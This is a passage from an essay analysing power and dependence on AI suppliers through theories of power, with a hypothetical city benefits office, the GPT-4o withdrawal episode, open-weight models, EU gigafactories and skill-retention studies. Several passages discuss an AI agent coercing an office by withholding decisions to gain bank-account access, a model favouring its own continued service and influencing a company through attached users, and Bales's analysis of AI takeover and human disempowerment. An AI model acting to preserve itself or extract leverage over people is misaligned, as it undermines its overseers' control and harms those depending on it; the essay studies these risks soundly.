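In the third case, the company has closed. The system still runs on the city's computers, but nobody there knows how to change it. Landlords choose lease dates to suit its quarterly checks, tenants keep gifts of cash out of their accounts, and the council bases its budget on the number of approvals it expects.

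The table shows who has power over the office or the applicants in each case.

| What power requires | Company's message | Agent that could make demands | System that nobody directs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actor that others depend on (Emerson) | The company | The agent, if it counts as an actor | Nobody |
| Intended effects (Russell) | The company | The agent, if it gets the access it wants | Nobody |
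| Compliance for fear of a sanction (Bachrach and Baratz) | The company | The agent, if the office gives in to a threat | Nobody |
| An agent's capacity, used or not (Lukes) | The company | The agent, already | The council, if it could replace the system |
| Effects on others, free of another's control (Lazar) | The company | The agent, if the company can't control it | Perhaps the system |
| A structure that limits people's choices | The arrangement that left no alternative | The same arrangement | The same arrangement |

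Under every definition on which power has a holder, the company holds the power in the case of the message. The system delivers the company's threat but has no more power than a printed letter would.

The definitions differ most on the agent, because it has not yet done anything. Under Russell's definition and Bachrach and Baratz's, an observer could not say the agent had power until it got its way. That is too late for someone deciding whether to install it, who needs to know beforehand what it could do. The capacity view is more useful here, although it requires evidence that the agent has a stable goal and could act on it.

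In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales examines what might follow if AI systems sought power. Bales distinguishes domination, in which AI has illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build good lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over where civilization goes. An AI system can become more capable without causing any of these. Similarly, when a researcher cures cancer, both the researcher and the patients gain wealth and abilities. Harm would require a further step, such as a system taking resources that people need, or controlling people so that they can't switch it off.

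A system's goals affect how far this would go. One that aims only to give advice on a single share trade in the next minute has little reason to control society, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, for ever, might have more. Bales also points out that an AI system would want control over people only while their labour was useful to it or they could threaten it. In Emerson's terms, people would have nothing to bargain with if an agent needed nothing from them. An agent that still needed them might prefer trade to force, because force invites retaliation. The benefits agent could offer faster decisions in return for access to bank accounts, and the office might see this as an ordinary business proposal.

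Bales assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and asks what would follow, but doubts that they will seek power insatiably. Bales therefore explains what an AI agent could do with leverage, but leaves open how likely any agent is to want it.

The system that nobody directs has the largest effect on daily life in the city, yet under most of the definitions neither it nor anyone else holds power. Lazar's conditions come closest to including the system, since nobody controls it. But if it only applies fixed rules, it's doubtful that it could do otherwise, and people adapt to it much as farmers adapt to rain.

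### Who had leverage over GPT-4o

The return of GPT-4o within a day of its removal in August 2025 tests these definitions. The model's users clearly had leverage, since they demanded something OpenAI had decided against and got it. OpenAI depended on them for revenue, so if it gave in for fear of losing subscribers, the episode also fits Bachrach and Baratz's conditions. OpenAI said it was responding to what users needed and liked. If so, they had influence, but not power in Bachrach and Baratz's sense.

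OpenAI had leverage too, because only the company could bring the model back. It did so only for paying users, so people attached to GPT-4o had to subscribe to keep it. Users could therefore overcome OpenAI's resistance on one point while still depending on the company.

The model helped to cause its own return because people became attached to its style, much as a man carrying a wallet helps to cause his own robbery. The studies of the episode analysed users' posts, so they recorded demands made by people but could not show whether the model was trying to stay in service.

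If GPT-4o did favour staying in service, however, Abizadeh's test might credit it with some power in August, since the outcome it favoured came about. The political theorists Brian Barry and Keith Dowding would call this luck. *Power and luck* (2012) gives the example of Mexico, whose interests tend to match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do. This makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, but no more powerful. Luck can also end, as GPT-4o's did when OpenAI retired it in February 2026 despite the protests.

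One can separate luck from power by asking what would have happened if the model had favoured a different outcome. If the godfather changes his mind, his henchmen change course. If GPT-4o had favoured its retirement in August, most of its users would presumably still have wanted it back, because they wanted it for themselves, which points to luck. Some of the most attached users might have respected its preference, though, and a model that told devoted users what it wanted could perhaps influence a company's decisions through them. Nothing so far suggests that this happened with GPT-4o, but an AI agent could gain leverage this way while controlling only what it writes.

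### Bargaining and blame

Lukes takes from Morriss three reasons for asking who has power. People want to know whom they have to persuade or avoid, whom to hold responsible, and how good or bad a society's arrangements are.

When the message comes from the company, the office can easily tell whom to persuade. Staff should call the company, because pleading with the software would achieve nothing. With the AI agent, they might offer access to a few records in return for normal service, but this could teach it that holding back decisions works. They would do better to ask the company for an earlier version, if it can still supply one. When nobody directs the system, a concession would be wasted because there is no one to bargain with.

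Among people, power and responsibility usually go together. Lukes describes the powerful as those whom others can hold responsible for important outcomes, and Morriss notes that people can escape blame by showing that they lacked the power to act. But on Lazar's conditions, an AI agent might have power without being the kind of thing that anyone can sensibly blame. *AI Narrative Breakdown* warns that treating AI systems as independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and use them.

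This is a real danger, but it doesn't follow that an AI system can never hold power. Two parties can both have power over a third. If the benefits agent extracted access to bank accounts, the company would still be answerable for selling an agent it could not control, and the office would still be answerable for relying on it.

People can also be responsible for a result nobody intended. Lukes discusses cities in which people on ordinary incomes can't find decent housing. The shortage results from the separate decisions of renters, lenders, builders and planners, none of whom set out to cause it. But politicians who could do something about it and don't count as powerful and share the blame. A council that left the abandoned benefits system running would be in the same position if it could afford to replace it.

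Morriss thinks people can criticize a society for leaving some of its members powerless without showing that anyone dominates them. Lukes replies that complaints about powerlessness and domination are rarely so separate, because there is often somebody who could help. A tenant whom the system wrongly refuses help with her rent is short the same amount of money in all three cases. The cases differ in whether anyone can correct the mistake and whether that person has any reason to listen to her.

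## Ways to reduce dependence on AI and their limits

A benefits office can do more for a wrongly rejected tenant if it can manage without its AI supplier, or if the supplier depends on the office's business. Emerson's four balancing operations cover both possibilities. The weaker party can reduce the stronger party's power by wanting less of what it provides or by finding alternatives. It can also increase its own power, without reducing the stronger party's, by giving the stronger party more to lose or by forming a coalition.

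### Wanting less from AI

The city could go back to annual eligibility checks, which would cut the number of caseworkers needed to replace the system from 160 to 40. But some tenants whose incomes had risen would keep getting help for up to a year. The office would need less of what AI suppliers sell, so every supplier would have less power over it, as would any government that can give those suppliers orders.

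Banning AI does not by itself make people want less of what it provides. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023, then dropped the ban that May. Pupils could still use the chatbot on their own phones, and presumably wanted quick answers as much as before. Bans work better when someone can enforce them, as in the supervised programming contests, or when the system was only an aid. In February 2020 a Dutch court ordered the government to stop using SyRI, a program that combined personal records to flag possible benefit fraud. Complying was probably manageable, because SyRI only flagged cases for officials to investigate.

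Refusing AI across a whole country can do more harm, though Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT reduced programmers' output only modestly and temporarily.

Emerson expected people to withdraw when circumstances blocked the other three operations, and he linked withdrawal to the lowered aspirations of people in oppressed castes. Withdrawal is a good remedy only for things people can do without. A tenant who stops applying after several rejections no longer has to meet the system's requirements, but she still can't pay her rent.

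### Adding suppliers

One of Emerson's examples of the second operation is the extended family among the Hopi, a Native American people, where a child depends on several "mothers" instead of one. Each woman has less power over the child, but the child still needs just as much mothering. Similarly, using several AI suppliers gives each one less power over the user but doesn't reduce the user's need for AI.

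The invented figures for the benefits office show the difference. Suppose a common data format made it cheap to move to the rival product, or the office had kept a few caseworkers in practice. Dependence on AI as a whole is the gap between the best AI system and the caseworkers, in millions of dollars over three years:

| Situation in year five | Dependence on the supplier | Dependence on AI as a whole |
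|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Moving to the rival costs 0.5 instead of 4.7 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| Going back to caseworkers costs 0.5 instead of 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Both changes | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Easier switching removes most of the current supplier's power over the office, but the office depends on AI as much as before. Switching would not help if all the systems had the same fault, or if a national government ordered every supplier to reject the same applicants. Caseworkers would help if the systems shared a fault. The government could also order caseworkers to reject those applicants, but some of them might refuse.

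### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A user who has downloaded such a model can keep using it whatever the developer later decides. Published models also reduce the power of developers that keep their weights private, because customers who reject those developers' terms can use a published model instead.

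The open-weight alternative is now quite good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the date when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows until the next open release, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out a month before. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January at four months. Developers may have better unreleased models, but customers can't buy those.

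Moonshot charged half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). An office that lost access to a closed model and switched to one like Kimi might therefore give up a few months of AI progress but save money, apart from the cost of rebuilding its tools.

But the largest open models need a lot of hardware. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an earlier model in the series, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, these would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than ordinary office computers have. *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot, the developer, ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model. Publishing the weights lets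 other companies host the model, so customers can choose among hosts. This reduces the developer's power but not that of the owners of data centres and chips.

A developer can also stop publishing new versions of an open model, which would leave users with a copy that gradually becomes outdated. And cheap open models could increase dependence on AI as a whole by leading more organizations to build their work around it.

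### Publicly funded computing

The European Union (EU) plans up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI. Industry will lead them, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, although they are sometimes mistaken for public computing. The EU and member states will jointly buy computing time as an "anchor customer", a large early buyer that makes the investment less risky.

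The EU's planned AI gigafactories have a headline budget of €30 billion, of which about €10 billion would be public money, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026). Much of this funding is uncertain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the firm EU commitment at around €1 billion, with the rest depending on a budget that member states have yet to agree. In November the organizers moved one of the two bidding deadlines to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

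If the plan works, it will reduce the power of American cloud companies over European users, and the American government's power over both. It will do less to reduce dependence on American chips. *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* reports that the European Commission signed letters of intent with three American suppliers, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to secure hardware. Still, a cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas an export ban would leave installed chips running for years, which would give Europe time to respond.

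Data centres do not supply models either. A Commission report quoted in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) predicts that European businesses and authorities will "continue to rely on US AI providers". Open-weight models could fill part of that gap because European data centres can run them without the developer's permission.

### Whether drills preserve skill

Being able to give work back to people reduces the power of every AI supplier, but only if people can still do it. Airlines, hospitals and power companies have more experience than most organizations in maintaining skills that people rarely use.

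Airlines send pilots to simulators, and US rules require training in manual flight, according to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 57 pilots who each had four simulator sessions a year had to land by hand after the autopilot failed. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains went outside the limits for a licence test, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had made about three landings in the previous month, and the first officers about 17.

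Haslbeck and colleagues credit everyday flying for the difference, though the captains were also twenty years older, flew a much heavier aircraft, and had spent their recent simulator sessions more on decisions than on hand flying. *Flying the Needles* (2016) removed some of this doubt by testing 126 captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul routes. Long-haul pilots did worse, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience.

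Pilots' judgement fades faster than their skill at flying by hand. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots on tasks they had trained in but no longer practised, such as navigating by radio beacon. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse. Closely following what a system does may therefore help preserve judgement, although the study is too small to establish that.

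Hand flying on real flights seems to be the best way for pilots to keep their manual skills, but airlines don't always allow it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that most airlines in a small survey considered this practice essential, yet many discouraged or banned it. Some pilots also avoided it because they feared that flight-monitoring software would flag their deviations. Pilots' own judgments of their skills can't replace a test. In Gillen (2010), 30 pilots rated their skills highly and then flew below the standard for certification.

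Studies in health care have found that practice helps, but they differ on how often people need it. In *Effects of deliberate practice at different training frequencies on long-term retention*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained 148 new nurses in resuscitation and gave half of them a refresher three months later. At six months, the nurses who had the refresher scored 57.7 for overall skill and the others scored 54.6, but the difference was not significant after statistical adjustment. Nurses who had resuscitated a real patient kept their skills better, though there were only 11 of them. Another study, summarized in *Advanced Clinical Neonatal Nursing Students' Transfer of Performance*, found that monthly practice worked better than practice every three, six or twelve months.

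The right interval also depends on the skill. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, emergency airway skills decline four to six months after training, but the skill of inserting a dialysis catheter lasts for a year. In *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, continuous practice at home prevented a decline in keyhole-surgery skills. Nobody seems to have measured how fast people lose the ability to judge a benefit claim.

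Power companies and hospitals also rehearse losing their computers. After hackers cut electricity to part of Ukraine in December 2015, crews restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. The attack was one reason American regulators studied how to restore a grid without its control software (FERC and NERC, 2017). NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017) compares manual operation to a spare tyre and predicts that the ability to sustain it will decline over time.

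Such exercises are good at finding gaps in a plan. According to one American grid exercise, reported by Utility Dive, losing communications would essentially halt the restoration of power, so the fallback itself depended on communications. A German university hospital, described in *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals*, spent eight months finding every process that relied on computers and writing paper procedures where needed, then rehearsed a 72-hour outage. These exercises show whether people know what to do, but not whether they would do it well a year later.

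The benefits office would therefore probably do better to have a few caseworkers decide real applications every week than to hold an annual drill. If it picked those applications at random and hid the system's decisions until the caseworkers had finished, it would also find some of the applications the system had wrongly rejected.

### Giving the stronger side more to lose

The usual way to make the stronger party more dependent is to give it status, which, as Emerson notes, requires little from the giver. The city could let its supplier use the office as a showcase. If that brought the supplier $1 million of new business, and the city could end the arrangement, the supplier's dependence on the office would rise from $0.8 million to $1.8 million. The supplier's power over the office would still be $5.0 million, but the office would have more to bargain with.

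Large buyers can do this on a bigger scale. France has committed to ordering €100 million of computing capacity from a gigafactory on its territory, according to Agence Europe. Governments also issue the permits and licences that developers need for data centres and chip exports. But a government that has spent heavily on a supplier also has more to lose, and might hesitate to enforce a rule that could ruin the supplier.

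It is unclear what this operation would mean for an AI system. If a system wants nothing, people can't give it anything to lose. A developer might train a system to value its users' approval or its own continued use, so that people could threaten to withhold either. But a system that values staying in use also has a reason to make itself hard to remove. Sienicki and Sienicki add that continued operation may help a system reach some other goal, depending on its design and constraints. Keeping the ability to restore an earlier version looks safer, because it works whatever the system wants.

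### Coalitions of users, workers and states

Suppose twenty cities with the same supplier negotiate together. The supplier makes $1.5 million from each city over three years and can normally replace a lost city with a new customer worth $0.7 million, so it loses $0.8 million when one leaves. If all twenty left at once and it found only five replacements, it would lose $26.5 million, or about $1.3 million per city. Negotiating together gives the cities more power by making them harder to replace. Unless losing twenty customers would bankrupt the supplier, the cities would still have less power than it does, since leaving would cost them up to $100 million in total. They might gain more by sharing the cost of software that moves their records to a rival supplier.

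Unions use the same operation against employers. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from counting AI-written text as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI. The contract increased the writers' power over the studios but not over the companies that sell AI. The strike worked because the studios still needed writers, and they may not always. Users can organize too, but the campaign to keep GPT-4o available won only six more months, and OpenAI did not give in again once fewer people relied on the model.

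Laws can help people who would never manage to organize. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor and is due to end switching charges in January 2027. Easier switching reduces each company's power over its customers by improving their alternatives. Legislators could also require AI suppliers to give long notice before withdrawing a service. Users would have time to adjust but would be just as dependent in the long run.

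A state strong enough to protect users from a supplier can also make its own demands on that supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Users then depend partly on the state's restraint and on courts that can enforce it.

### Getting used to the demands

People can also respond to an imbalance with cost reduction, which makes demands less painful to meet but no easier to refuse. Emerson's examples are the psychological case of a "painless" loss of freedom among members of low castes, and factories that find cheaper ways to make what their customers want.

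Both kinds can occur with AI. The tenant who keeps her sister's gifts out of her bank account may come to see this as common sense. The office might automate the transfer of applicants' records to its supplier, so that a concession that once took staff a week now takes no effort. In both cases, complaints would fall and satisfaction scores would rise, but neither the tenant nor the office would find it easier to leave.

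Emerson thought that cost reduction tends to deepen and stabilize relations. Some of it is harmless, such as learning to fill in a new form as part of using a new system. People's mood is a poor guide to whether they have become freer or merely more comfortable, so one has to ask what they would lose by leaving.

### When dependence is worth having

Hardly anyone would give up electricity to be free of the power company, and people with type 1 diabetes need insulin to survive. In both cases the benefits of dependence far outweigh the risks. Depending on AI may also be worthwhile if it finds treatments or gets help to tenants sooner, and removing all dependence would mean giving up those benefits.

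But electricity is safe to depend on partly because power companies, unlike most AI suppliers, have to serve everyone, and regulators often limit their prices. Anyone can also notice a power cut, whereas the office can't recognize a wrong rejection unless somebody there can judge an application. Medicine is a closer comparison, since patients can't judge a drug themselves and rely on trials, regulators and doctors who don't work for the manufacturer.

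A dependence worth having can still be expensive. In the United States, three companies sold nearly all the insulin and raised their list prices for years. Since 2023, federal law has capped insulin payments at $35 a month for people on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The cap limits what these patients must give up to get insulin, even though they need it as much as before.

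The comparison with electricity therefore holds for an AI service if the supplier can't arbitrarily refuse or exploit its users, someone independent can check the results, and people can cope while they replace the service. A translator with three interchangeable chatbots comes close to meeting these conditions. The benefits office does not, but it could get closer without giving up AI by negotiating a contract that guarantees service during a move to another supplier, and by paying caseworkers to keep deciding some applications themselves.
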